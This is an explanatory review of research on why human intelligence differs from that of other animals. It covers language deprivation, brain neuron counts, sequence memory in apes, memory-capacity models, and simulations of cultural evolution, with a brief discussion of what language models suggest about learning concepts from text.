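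Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, studied 153 children aged three to seven, including 96 who were deaf or hard of hearing, 27 of whom had signed from birth. An experimenter dropped two or three balls into a wooden elephant, and the children had to say whether all of them had come out of its trunk. The odds of getting both small-number trials right were about 2.6 times as high for children who had learned a language from birth. It didn't matter whether the language was signed or spoken, so deafness itself probably wasn't the cause. The researchers had expected early language to make no difference, because infants and many animals can keep track of two or three objects.

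There were only two such trials, and a child who guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. The early learners also came from better-off families on average, though the analysis allowed for this. If the result is correct, it makes other evidence from language deprivation harder to interpret. Monkeys and fish can track small quantities without language, so children are unlikely to need words to do so. Late exposure to language might affect memory, attention or development more generally, which could also explain poor results on harder tasks.

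Fedorenko and colleagues explain the harm in a similar way, saying that delays are unsurprising because children without language miss much of what others could tell them. They add that people who grow up without language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build causal chains. These abilities show that language isn't strictly necessary for complex thought, but they don't show how much easier complex thought is to acquire with language. Quam and colleagues cite research in which deaf children with early exposure to American Sign Language did better on analogies, a form of relational reasoning.

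### Naming things and blocking inner speech

Experimenters can't deprive people of language, but they can make it more or less useful for a task. Lupyan and colleagues summarise studies in which people learned categories more easily when the categories had names, or when their parts were easy to name. In other studies, a task that occupied people's inner speech made it harder for them to learn rules or to concentrate on a single feature, such as colour.

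Some people with aphasia have similar trouble. They may fail to see that cherries and bricks are alike in being red, and some do badly on reasoning problems that don't appear to involve words. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that brain damage often extends from language areas to neighbouring areas that support reasoning, so it can impair both language and reasoning even if neither depends on the other. So a patient who has lost language and still reasons well is better evidence than one who has lost both. However, such a patient only shows that someone can do the task without language. Most people might still do it faster or more accurately with words.

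The studies of healthy volunteers avoid the problem of brain damage, but a task that blocks inner speech may also take up attention or memory. Fedorenko and colleagues say that some of the effects cannot clearly be attributed to the language network, and they cite a study in which sorting objects into categories did not engage it. But they accept that words and other symbols can help with some tasks, so Lupyan and colleagues are a little unfair to say that their opponents see language as "strictly communicative".

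Labels can also help with relations. Fedorenko and colleagues mention studies in which children did better at comparing sizes after someone called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". Teaching apes a symbol for "same" has had similar benefits, which may be why the three chimpanzees that matched pairs without being rewarded for correct answers had all worked with tokens before. A plastic token has no grammar and isn't part of a conversation, so if it is enough to draw an ape's attention to sameness, the benefit comes from having a symbol. A full language would then just be an efficient way to acquire thousands of symbols.

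### Can two separate abilities have grown up together?

Lupyan and colleagues respond to the brain-scan evidence mainly by arguing that two abilities can be separate in an adult even if one helped to build the other. With practice, the processing of sounds and grammar becomes specialised, and scans then show it in its own part of the brain. Pleyer and Hartmann (2019), in *Constructing a Consensus on Language Evolution?*, report a related point by the psychologist Elizabeth Bates, who warned that people often confuse whether an ability is a separate module, where it is in the brain and whether it is innate. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

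The reply is clearly right about some of the evidence. A man with aphasia who can still do algebra presumably learned it from teachers who explained it in words. His case shows that he can use algebra without language, but it doesn't show whether he could have learned it that way. Understanding that other people can hold false beliefs may be similar. People who lose language as adults generally keep this ability, while people who grow up without a shared language, such as deaf homesigners, often seem to lack it. We would expect this pattern if language helps to build the ability and then becomes unnecessary, although the evidence from homesigners is thin.

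Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the language network is already separate from other networks in young children. But the evidence starts at about age four, after children have been learning words for years. The critical period is from about six months to three years, when children are hard to keep still in a scanner. They acknowledge that nobody knows what these areas do before a child learns language. So the separation in four-year-olds is evidence against a lasting dependence on the language network, but not against an early one.

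Language could build an ability in two ways. It could just deliver information, as when a parent explains that Grandma doesn't know about the surprise party. Or the words themselves could help, by giving the child a compact way to represent something. Fedorenko and colleagues accept the first, since they think language transformed our species by making cumulative culture possible. The evidence for the second is good for exact numbers and moderate for categories and relations. For most other concepts, researchers haven't yet separated the two.

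The evidence on number alone suggests that language supports both communication and abstraction. Early humans must have had some capacity for abstract thought before they had words for its results. Once they had words, their children could start from concepts that few of them would have invented on their own. A small improvement in either communication or abstraction could then have made the other more useful, but nobody has measured how strong this feedback was in hominins.

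### What language models add

Lupyan and colleagues think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, support their view. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next piece of a text. A model starts with no knowledge of language or anything else, but after training it can infer what a speaker means, summarise documents and help to diagnose patients. Lupyan and colleagues argue that predicting text well requires a model to learn much of the structure of the world that people write about, including causal relations that some researchers thought nobody could learn by passive observation.

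This is strong evidence that text contains much usable conceptual structure and that a learner can extract it without a body or senses. It is much weaker evidence about how people acquire concepts. A model trains on orders of magnitude more language than anyone hears in a lifetime, while a child can also see, touch and experiment. And the text exists because people already had the concepts and wrote about them. Even if language only transmitted thoughts, we would expect a powerful enough learner to recover many of them from a large library.

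Models also tend to do better on many tasks when they generate intermediate steps before answering, which Lupyan and colleagues compare to inner speech. The comparison is reasonable, but the steps also give the model extra computation and a place to store partial results. A column of figures can do the same for an accountant without containing any words.

Fedorenko and colleagues instead cite language models as an example of fluent language without equally good thinking. Lupyan and colleagues reply that a model may use different internal mechanisms for grammar and for medical diagnosis, but that it still learned to diagnose by training on language. They make the same argument about adult brains, but it is more convincing for models because we know what they were trained on. It shows that language was sufficient for this kind of learner, but not whether anything else would have been.

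To find out, researchers would have to compare models trained on language with equally powerful models trained only on other data, using nonverbal versions of the tasks. Lupyan and colleagues predict that the models without language would match many animal abilities but struggle with analogies, other people's beliefs and the wide range of skills unrelated to survival. They cite one partial comparison, in which image-recognition networks matched human visual processing much better when their training included language. But that study's title credits "a large and diverse dataset" as well as language, and a closer match to human visual processing doesn't show that a network reasons better.

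Even with unlimited computing power, it would be hard to fairly compare models trained on text with models trained on video, the obvious alternative. Much video shows people using tools, following recipes and playing games that they learned about through language. A model could pick up some of the same concepts by watching, even if researchers removed every word from the footage.

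## Could greater mental capacity alone explain the leap?

Children can inherit concepts through words only if they can remember the words. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people learn roughly 2,000 bits a day about word meanings from birth to adulthood. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In the same research, the estimate for everything a person knows about language is 12.5 million bits, which would take about 17 years to learn at that rate. Other animals probably cannot store this much. According to the capacity hypothesis, limits like this are the main difference between human and ape minds.

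Cantlon and Piantadosi include in capacity both how much mental systems can store and how quickly information passes between them. An ape with better insight into other apes' intentions would gain little if that insight didn't reach the systems for learning and memory. They therefore argue that the genetic change was global and was enough to produce all the differences in kind between human and animal thought. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says that Darwin was right about differences of degree, but that these lead to differences in kind.

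If greater mental capacity alone explains the leap, other species should have some success at tasks that supposedly only humans can do. Species should also differ measurably on simple tests of learning and memory, and small increases in capacity should be able to produce new kinds of ability.

### Near misses and slow learners

The partial successes of apes, monkeys and crows at relational matching, nested brackets and the three-stage puzzle box all fit the first prediction. Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a child and a bonobo who both began learning spoken English and a keyboard of symbols at three months old. Over nine months of testing at about age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than it produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put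 some coke in the water". But it had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to the burden on its memory.

Apes' partial success is weak evidence that greater mental capacity explains the leap. If humans had instead gradually evolved a special talent for grammar, we would also expect apes to have a little of it.

The second prediction is more distinctive, because simple tests don't call for grammar or insight into other minds. In one test, the animal has to tip over the odd object out of three to find food. Cantlon and Piantadosi report how many trials different species needed to reach 90% correct:

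| Species | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Children aged six | 96 |
| Children aged three to five | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | Still at chance after 4,800 |

The gap is also large in memory for pictures. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in a five-hour experiment, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. But the gap nearly disappears in a test where numerals flash briefly on a screen and participants must touch their locations in order. Chimpanzees who had practised for a year generally scored within the human range with five numerals, though with six they got 65% right, compared with 80% for people.

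So the human advantage ranges from almost nothing to an estimated fiftyfold for pictures, which is surprising if one global capacity is responsible. Different tasks may depend on it to different degrees, but nobody has measured how much. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human capacity, but none of these tests yields that figure. They admit that capacity is hard to measure, partly because people recode what they have to remember. Someone who notices that 149162536 is the first six square numbers hardly has to memorise any digits. People learn that trick from school, so a high score on a memory test can reflect culture as well as genes.

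### How a memory limit can hide a rule

Cantlon and Piantadosi support the third prediction partly with a computer model that looks for short programs, like the ones Dehaene and colleagues proposed for shapes. Suppose that a learner hears the sequence abbabbabb. It can store the nine letters, or it can store

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

The inner "pair" joins two b's, the outer one puts an a in front of them, and "repeat" produces the result three times. If we count every instruction, letter and number as one piece, this program has seven pieces, which makes it shorter than the sequence. A learner who finds the program knows how the sequence should continue.

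Now suppose that the learner can remember only six letters, abbabb. The 3 in the program becomes a 2, but the program still has seven pieces, so storing the letters takes less space. With *k* repetitions, the sequence has 3*k* letters and the program has the same seven pieces, so the rule saves space only when 3*k* is greater than 7. A learner therefore has a reason to adopt the rule if it has room for nine letters but not if it has room for only six, even though it can carry out the same instructions in both cases.

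Our way of counting is cruder than Cantlon and Piantadosi's. They compared every possible sequence with the shortest program that would produce it, and found that patterns became detectable once the learner could use more than four or five items. With less memory, even an ideal learner would mostly have to memorise.

Children's development seems to fit this explanation. According to one theory, children can represent increasingly complex relations as they grow, and can represent relations among four things at about age eleven. Among children aged three to five, this capacity accounted for 80% of the age-related variation in understanding false beliefs, even though tests of that understanding don't look like memory tests.

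Chimpanzees are a problem for the model. If they can remember five numerals about as well as people can, they should be close to the point where rules become worth finding. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that finding a rule means comparing items while holding them in mind, which is harder than recalling the items' positions. This is probably true, but then the number of items an animal can remember isn't a good measure of the capacity that matters.

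They also cite a theorem about the regular grammars described earlier, which can't handle unlimited nesting. A computer can recognise only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input. That is very little memory. In base 2, log(log *n*) is 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols and only 5 for one of about 4.3 billion. Cantlon and Piantadosi call crossing this threshold a "quantum jump", in which slightly more memory allows a different kind of computation.

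We don't think the theorem supports a jump between apes and humans, because it describes how memory grows as inputs become longer without limit, and a brain's memory is fixed in size. Strictly speaking, a chimpanzee's memory and one twice as large can both handle only regular languages. More memory still helps, but gradually. A simple counter with *b* bits can track up to 2^*b* − 1 unfinished phrases, which is 7 for three bits and 63 for six. Remembering which noun belongs to each phrase would take more memory.

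The program-learning model is therefore the better argument, along with the observation that some neural networks gained abilities only when they became very large.

### Why count neurons?

Cantlon and Piantadosi think capacity depends on the number and density of neurons in the cortex. They cite evidence that the number of cortical neurons predicts how well a species can judge quantities or hold back a habitual response. Human fetuses produce these neurons for longer than other primate fetuses do, so evolution could have added more by extending an existing process.

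Brain mass is only a rough guide to the number of neurons because neurons vary in size and the mass includes wiring, supporting cells and blood vessels. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample. By this method, humans have about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. She estimates that the chimpanzee cortex has about 6 billion. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours and has about 257 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and only about 5.6 billion are in the cortex. Crows have small brains with densely packed neurons, which Cantlon and Piantadosi think explains why crows do as well as monkeys on many tests.

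Whales may be an exception. Researchers using a different counting method estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. If that is right, neuron count can't be the whole explanation. Whales' neurons are less densely packed, which might slow communication between them, and whales have no hands for making tools.

Neanderthals had hands, fire and brains slightly larger than ours, but they never developed farming or writing. Nobody can count the neurons in a fossil skull, so Neanderthals may have had fewer than we do, or the same number with different connections. But our own species also went a long time without farming or writing, so greater capacity was clearly not enough to produce them, though it may have been necessary.

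Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that greater capacity started a cycle of learning and invention that snowballed over millions of years of cultural evolution, and they describe writing as a way to store information outside the brain. They therefore claim only that no other *genetic* change was needed. This is more plausible than claiming that bigger brains would have produced science by themselves, but it attributes much of the leap to accumulated knowledge, as the communication hypothesis does.

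### A memory for order

A related proposal is that memory for the order of events was decisive. In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) argue that other animals can't faithfully represent the order of arbitrary events. People need order for almost everything they do with language, such as telling "killer whale" from "whale killer". They collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, and found that animals often took hundreds or thousands of trials to tell apart short sequences that people learn in tens of trials.

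They explain this with a model in which each stimulus leaves a fading trace. While a stimulus is present, the strength *m* of its trace rises towards 1 at a rate proportional to 1 − *m*. While it is absent, *m* falls towards 0 at a rate proportional to *m*. The animal remembers only how strong each trace is at the end.

Suppose that a trace covers half its remaining distance to 1 in each second that the stimulus is present, and loses 80% of its strength in each second that it is absent. An animal sees two one-second flashes, each of light A or light B. After AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.5 and fallen to 0.1, while the trace of B is 0.5. If we plot the two traces as a point on a graph, we can measure how far each sequence is from AB:

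| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BA | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.82 |

The model predicts that BB is the hardest sequence to tell from AB and that AA is the easiest, and animals show the same order of difficulty. Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions of animals' performance were wrong by an average of 5.9 percentage points. If animals remembered which stimulus came first and which came second, there would be little reason for BB to be especially hard.

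None of those studies tested great apes in a way that could check the model. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) therefore gave the task to four bonobos, including Kanzi. The bonobos had to press one button if a screen turned blue and then yellow, for example, and another button for the other three sequences. After an average of 2,370 trials, the group was still close to chance. Five students reached 79% correct after about 22 trials. Kanzi was right slightly more than 60% of the time on every sequence over the whole experiment, so he may have learned something. A separate test of whether bonobos use fading traces was inconclusive.

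The bonobos might also have failed because they didn't realise that order mattered. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) used a task meant to make the importance of order obvious. An experimenter put a ball of paper towel and then a treat into an upright tube, and the paper stopped the treat from falling out of reach. In the reverse order, the treat was lost. One chimpanzee learned to respond correctly after 324 trials. No chimpanzee finished the comparison version, in which the order predicted the reward but didn't cause it, so we can't tell whether the causal connection helped.

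The causal connection did help people. Children aged three to eleven were right 78% of the time with it and 52% without it, and adults 81% and 69%. Since children of eight or nine speak fluently, a poor score on an arbitrary version of the task doesn't show that someone can't represent order. But the children had only 12 test trials, compared with thousands for the bonobos, and might well have learned with more. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, correctly reply that the apes and monkeys still found the task very hard. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) raises a different objection, that birds and mammals can mentally simulate events, so any limit on their handling of sequences must be narrower than its proponents claim.

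Cantlon and Piantadosi count poor sequence memory as evidence for the capacity hypothesis, citing the 108 experiments. But Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference in learning speed among the non-human species. If capacity rises gradually with the number of cortical neurons, monkeys should learn faster than pigeons. The tasks varied so much that the analysis could have missed a moderate difference. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests a divide between humans and other species, which fits a specific change in memory better than it fits the capacity hypothesis.

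### Forty-eight apes

If apes had a single general capacity, we might also expect those that do well on one task to do well on others. Manuel Bohn and colleagues tested this in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026). They gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half. Repeating the tasks let them separate lasting differences between individuals from good and bad days.

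Individual apes differed in lasting ways. Apes that scored well on one non-social task tended to score well on others, but scores on social tasks, such as following a person's attention, were not correlated with each other or with the non-social scores. According to The Brighter Side's *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules*, this is evidence against a single general factor like the human *g*. Bohn says in Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* that the team did not find the clusters they would expect in people, but he stresses that the sample was small.

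Some of the tasks were also unreliable, which weakens correlations. If the true correlation between two abilities is 0.5, but only 40% of the variation in each test's scores reflects the ability, the correlation between the scores will be about 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. In a single comparison of 48 animals, unrelated abilities would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. So the non-social cluster is more informative than the absence of a social cluster, and it partly supports a general ability.

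Cantlon and Piantadosi's more basic answer is that they make no claim about differences within a species. Chimpanzees might all have nearly the same capacity and differ mainly in upbringing, motivation and practice. Their scores would then show no general factor, even if humans surpassed all of them because of greater capacity.

This is a good answer, but it also weakens some of their own evidence, which comes from differences within our species. They cite findings that children with better working memory were more likely to organise sequences hierarchically, and that children with better mental control did better on false-belief tests. If a lack of correlation among apes isn't evidence about what separates the species, these correlations among children can't be much evidence about it either.

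Comparisons between species don't have this problem. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* points out that if bigger brains improved thinking in general, monkeys should do worse than apes on every test, but they did not. The two-and-a-half-year-olds in Herrmann and colleagues' study are also hard to explain by capacity alone, since they surpassed chimpanzees on social tasks but not on physical ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that human capacity is still developing at that age, and they mention a view that apes can do anything a child can until about age three. That would explain the equal scores on physical tasks, but not why the children were already far ahead on social ones.

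### What result would refute it?

Cantlon and Piantadosi say that the ability to learn complex rules should depend on how many items a learner can represent at once. It would count against this claim if, for example, a species that could reliably hold and compare six items still couldn't learn a rule about four, given enough motivation and practice.

Researchers could also test the capacity explanation by temporarily reducing people's capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite evidence that adults solving analogies while remembering something else rely less on abstract relations and more on what the objects are. Capacity would look like a good explanation if people under a heavy enough load made the same errors as apes. If their errors remained different in kind, something besides capacity would have to separate humans from apes.

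The opposite experiment would help the ape by leaving every item in a sequence on the screen until it chose. If the ape then learned the rule quickly, memory had probably been the obstacle. If it still failed, Cantlon and Piantadosi could say that comparing the items also takes capacity. They would then need to measure that capacity independently of whether the ape solved the problem, because otherwise any failure could count as a lack of capacity.

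## Did several abilities have to mature together?

A large memory would do little for an ape that couldn't copy others accurately and had no wish to tell them anything. On the multi-factor hypothesis, general intelligence could appear only once all such abilities were in place. This would explain why other species have some of the abilities proposed so far, but none has science. However, abilities can combine in different ways, only some of which would produce a leap in intelligence.

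### Four ways to combine abilities

Suppose developing technology takes five abilities, such as memory, imitation and planning, and we score each from 0 (absent) to 1 (perfect). A hominin scores 0.95 on four of them and 0.10 on the fifth. The fifth score then rises to 0.95. The resulting improvement in the hominin's performance depends on how the abilities combine.

The abilities might add up, so that performance depends on their average. They might instead multiply, as when a task has five stages that each call for a different ability, and failure at any stage ruins the result. If each score is the independent chance of getting through one stage, the chance of getting through all five is the product of the scores, much as with the chain of copies described earlier. Or the weakest ability might set the limit, just as a group that stays together can walk only as fast as its slowest member.

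| How the abilities combine | Fifth ability at 0.10 | Fifth ability at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Weakest ability | 0.10 | 0.95 |

If the effects of the abilities add up, a species with one ability at a tenth of its full level does almost as well as a species with all of them at full level. If the effects multiply, or if the weakest ability sets the limit, it does about a tenth as well.

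The fifth ability seems responsible for the whole rise only because it came last. There is no critical value at which the product jumps. While the other four abilities stay the same, every increase of 0.01 in the fifth adds 0.008 to the product. If all five improve together, the product rises steeply but smoothly, from 0.03 when they are all at 0.5 to 0.17 when they are at 0.7 and 0.59 when they are at 0.9.

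A fourth possibility is that the abilities strengthen one another. Suppose a group's know-how and its skill at teaching start at the same level. In each generation, deaths and forgetting reduce both by 10%, and each gains an amount equal to 8% of the other. Both then shrink by 2% per generation, to 13% of their starting level after 100 generations. If the gain is 12% instead, both grow by 2% per generation, to more than seven times their starting level after 100 generations.

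This arrangement does have a critical value, at 10%, where the gains exactly replace the losses. Below it, know-how and teaching still help each other, but both fade away. So a theory of human origins that describes a virtuous circle also has to show that the feedback was strong enough to replace what each generation lost.

### Three parts of language

The most developed recent version of the multi-factor idea concerns language. In *What enables human language?*, Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) describe language as a convergence of physical, cognitive, social and cultural capacities, each with its own evolutionary history. They support this view with three examples and consider single-cause theories untenable given modern biology.

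The first is vocal production learning, the ability to acquire new sounds by listening. Speech depends on it, but other primates have little of it. It has evolved separately in some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants, apparently by drawing on some of the same ancient genes. One of these is FOXP2, which even fish have. Mice with the damaged version found in the British family had trouble learning new movements, and zebra finches learned their songs less well when researchers reduced the gene's activity in one part of the brain. Motivation matters too. Young finches practise singing without outside reward, much as babies babble, and they copy songs poorly if researchers block the receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in reward.

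The second example is grammar, some of which deaf homesigners develop alone. Homesigning children in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua all tend to put the gesture for an object before the gesture for the action, as in "grape eat". But in Nicaragua, a stable vocabulary appeared only after homesigners came together, and some grammatical uses of space became common only among the later pupils who learned from them. So individual minds, conversation and transmission between generations each seem to have contributed something different.

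The third is the urge to share information for its own sake. Apes that have learned some sign language show little interest in using it for anything except requests. Temperament may also have played a part. The Bengalese finch, a domesticated form of the wild white-rumped munia, is less aggressive than the munia and has lower levels of stress hormones. It also sings more complex songs and can learn the munia's, while munias struggle to learn its songs. Arnon and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that humans went through something similar, as less aggressive people survived better or had more children. But domestication changed many things about the finches at once, so the comparison can't show that tameness improved their singing.

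Arnon and colleagues suggest that other species may have some or even all of the conditions for grammar, but that only humans combine them. This fits the repeated failure to find a single ability that separates humans from other animals. The review is less informative about how the conditions combine, because it gives no minimum level for any of them. A lack of vocal learning does not seem to limit language, at least in people living today, because deaf people who grow up with a sign language have a full language without speech.

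The review is about language, not general intelligence as a whole, and people with severe aphasia can still reason well. Arnon says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The interaction of biology and culture* (2025) that the team wanted to show the value of combining many kinds of evidence, not to offer its own explanation of how language evolved.

### Why accurate copying is hard to start

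If several abilities were so valuable together, why didn't they appear together more often? *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) examines one obstacle, the start-up problem mentioned earlier, in which an animal gains little from copying its neighbours until they know something worth copying.

Many animals learn from others in a weaker way. A young monkey that follows its mother finds the same foods and learns to eat them by itself. This can keep a habit going for generations, but it can't preserve an improvement, because each monkey has to work out the technique for itself. Preserving improvements requires observational learning, in which an animal learns a new action by watching another perform it.

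In Boyd and Richerson's simpler model, an animal learns a useful skill alone with probability *δ*. The environment changes with probability *γ* in each generation, which makes the old skill useless. Some animals can also copy. To keep the formula short, we can assume that the skill is worth one unit of fitness, that learning it takes the same effort either way, and that each copier watches one randomly chosen animal. When copiers are rare, the average benefit of being able to copy is

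*δ*(1 − *γ*)(1 − *δ*)

The first term is the chance that the animal being watched has the skill, the second is the chance that the skill still works, and the third is the chance that the copier would not have learned it alone.

If only 5% of animals learn a hard skill alone, and the environment changes once in 100 generations on average, the benefit of copying is 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.05 units. Once nearly everyone copies, the skill builds up until about 84% of animals have it, which raises the first term to 0.84 and the benefit to 0.79. If the brain circuits for copying reduce fitness by 0.10 units, natural selection will therefore eliminate them when they are rare but keep them once they are common.

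The barrier is small for easy skills. If half of all animals can learn the skill alone, the benefit is 0.25 units when copiers are rare and 0.49 when they are common. The barrier is largest for hard skills, which are the ones that make culture so valuable. This model covers only skills that an individual could discover, but Boyd and Richerson found the same barrier in a second model, in which small improvements accumulate over generations.

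They call the barrier an "adaptive valley" and suggest that our ancestors crossed it by accident. The ability to understand what others want and believe might have evolved because it helped to predict their behaviour. It would then have helped with copying too, since an action is easier to imitate if you can see what it is for. This is a good example of how two abilities with different origins could become much more useful together. The theory's weakness is that apes also seem to understand other minds to some extent, so it has to explain why they didn't cross the valley.

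### When culture takes off in a simulation

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues used the simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* to look for a way across the valley. It begins with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, which would be five or six million years for humans. Individuals inherit a brain size and a tendency to learn alone or from others. Bigger brains hold more knowledge but increase the risk of dying, while knowledge reduces that risk and lets a group support more members.

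The researchers counted culture as cumulative when the average individual knew so much that someone with an average brain would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of discovering as much alone. Few combinations of settings led to this. The conditions that favoured it were:

- **Accurate copying.** The minimum was the demanding one described earlier. Fidelity here means the average share of another individual's knowledge that a learner acquires, which differs slightly from the probability of a correct copy.
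- **Capable individual learners.** Somebody has to discover the first things worth copying. But if individuals learn too well alone, copying rarely catches on.
- **Fairly even reproduction.** If the most knowledgeable individuals have nearly all the offspring, the population quickly evolves bigger brains for learning alone, loses the variation that social learning would need to spread, and often dies out. If knowledge makes no difference to the number of offspring, selection is too weak. The best results came close to monogamy.
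- **A rewarding environment.** Knowledge has to bring in enough food, or prevent enough deaths, to pay for a large brain.

When these conditions were right, the simulation produced the kind of feedback the multi-factor hypothesis depends on. Knowledge supported larger groups, larger groups had more to teach, and both favoured bigger brains and a longer learning period.

The conditions don't quite match the hypothesis, though. Individual learning had to be good but not too good, as in the model mentioned earlier where social learning took hold only at middling levels of ability. And two of the four conditions aren't mental abilities. If the simulation is right, an ape species could have had every ability it needed and still failed because of its mating system or food supply.

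The settings for copying and reproduction stayed fixed during each run, although in reality both could have evolved, and culture may itself have encouraged monogamy. The simulation reproduces some patterns in living animals, such as a link between brain size and group size in primates. This match supports its general account of brain evolution more than its account of the human take-off, which we know happened only once.

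Another computer model, in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, makes it harder to list the necessary skills. The paper argues that almost any skill could drive the feedback if it is mentally demanding, requires accurate social learning and helps its owner have more offspring. Toolmaking might have done this in one population and courtship in another.

### Gabora's two transitions

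In *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* (2018), the psychologist Liane Gabora and the anthropologist Cameron Smith propose two transitions, about two million years apart. They argue that hominins first became able to call up memories at will, without a reminder from their surroundings. They attribute this to larger brains, which could store each event in more detail. Someone who remembers that a thorn was sharp and tore the skin might think of it while hunting and get the idea of a pointed weapon, but someone who remembers only that it was a thorn has little reason to make that connection.

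In the second change, about 100,000 years ago, people gained the ability to switch between loose association and focused analysis. Loose association helps people find unexpected connections, and focused analysis helps them judge which ones are good. Loose association alone would have been risky, because a hunter who is constantly reminded of other things is easily distracted.

The first change could have involved a real threshold. In *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, Gabora and Steel (2017) apply mathematics from theories of how life began. In these theories, molecules that speed up one another's formation become a self-sustaining network once there are enough kinds of them. Memories might form a similar network by evoking one another.

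A simple random network shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose any two memories have a 1% chance of being linked. With 50 memories, each has about half a link on average, so most belong to small fragments and a train of thought soon ends. With 200 memories, each has about two links on average, and about 80% belong to a single connected network. This large network starts to form when the average passes one link per memory. More detailed memories would also raise the average, by making each link more likely. The capacity hypothesis therefore has a possible threshold, but nobody has measured the chance of a link in apes or hominins, so we can't say whether either was ever near it.

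The archaeological evidence fits the first transition only loosely. Gabora and Steel (2020), in *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution*, apply their approach to the change from Oldowan flakes to Acheulean hand-axes, which are harder to make. But *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a textbook chapter sympathetic to the same theory, says that tool design then hardly changed for over a million years, which fits Paige and Perreault's counts of toolmaking steps. So little change is surprising if the transition started a self-sustaining stream of ideas.

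Gabora and Smith also tested their two abilities in a simulation. Its agents had six body parts, and they invented poses and copied better ones from their neighbours. A hidden set of rules, which changed halfway through, determined how each pose scored. In some runs, agents could chain poses into sequences, a simple version of calling up one idea after another. In some, they could switch between small adjustments and bold changes. Scores kept rising indefinitely when agents could chain poses, but soon levelled off when they couldn't. Switching helped most after the rules changed, but had a negligible effect unless agents could also chain poses.

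Part of this result follows from the scoring. Every pose in a sequence earned an extra point, so longer sequences scored higher almost by definition. The result for switching is more interesting because it is a clear case of one ability being nearly worthless without another. It still only shows that two abilities *can* be related in this way. Gabora and Smith call the simulations simplistic and their account speculative.

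### Can a patchwork be wrong?

A fair criticism of the multi-factor hypothesis is that a long enough list of abilities will fit any evidence. If toolmaking became more complex 600,000 years ago, proponents can say that some ability matured then, and if little changed during the previous million years, they can say that one was still missing. The hypothesis predicts staggered milestones like those in the archaeological record, but it would fit most other dates equally well. Cantlon and Piantadosi made a similar objection to combining "silver bullets".

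An extreme example is the theory of massive modularity, which some evolutionary psychologists defended in the 1990s. It held that the human mind consists of hundreds or thousands of specialised modules, each evolved to solve a particular problem of hunter-gatherer life. *The Evolution of Intelligence* objects that neuroscientists have not found nearly that many modules, and that the environment shapes the brain more than researchers once thought. The theory also does not easily explain how humans can do algebra and build spacecraft, which hunter-gatherers never needed to do.

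Arnon and colleagues are less open to the criticism. The abilities they list are mostly modified versions of ones that other animals have, so biologists can study each separately and find, for instance, that bats have vocal learning. This means the abilities aren't included just to fill a gap in the theory. However, they say that their three abilities are only examples and that others may matter too. As long as anyone can add to the list after seeing the evidence, no observation can count against the theory.

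One advantage of the hypothesis over its rivals is that it easily explains why general intelligence is rare. Suppose general intelligence takes five abilities, each is good enough in one species in ten, and they evolve independently. Then only one species in 100,000 would have all five, though none is especially rare alone. About one species in 2,200 would have exactly four, so for every species with all five, we should find about 45 that are missing just one. Abilities probably don't evolve independently, and the real ratio could be far lower, but defenders of the hypothesis should still be able to point to some species that lack only one ability.

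### Species that have all but one

To make the hypothesis testable, its defenders would have to name the abilities in advance, set a minimum level for each, and measure them independently of the result they are supposed to explain. A species that fell well short on one ability but still had open-ended cumulative culture would then be a serious problem for the hypothesis. It would be a lesser problem if a species met every minimum and had no such culture, since our own species went without farming or writing for most of its existence.

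Capuchin monkeys are one candidate for a near miss. Boyd and Richerson describe them as among the cleverest animals. They use tools, live in groups and have many chances to watch one another, but good laboratory evidence suggested that they did not learn by observation. This is evidence that intelligence and social life don't automatically produce accurate copying. But capuchins also lack language, so copying may not be the only required ability they were missing.

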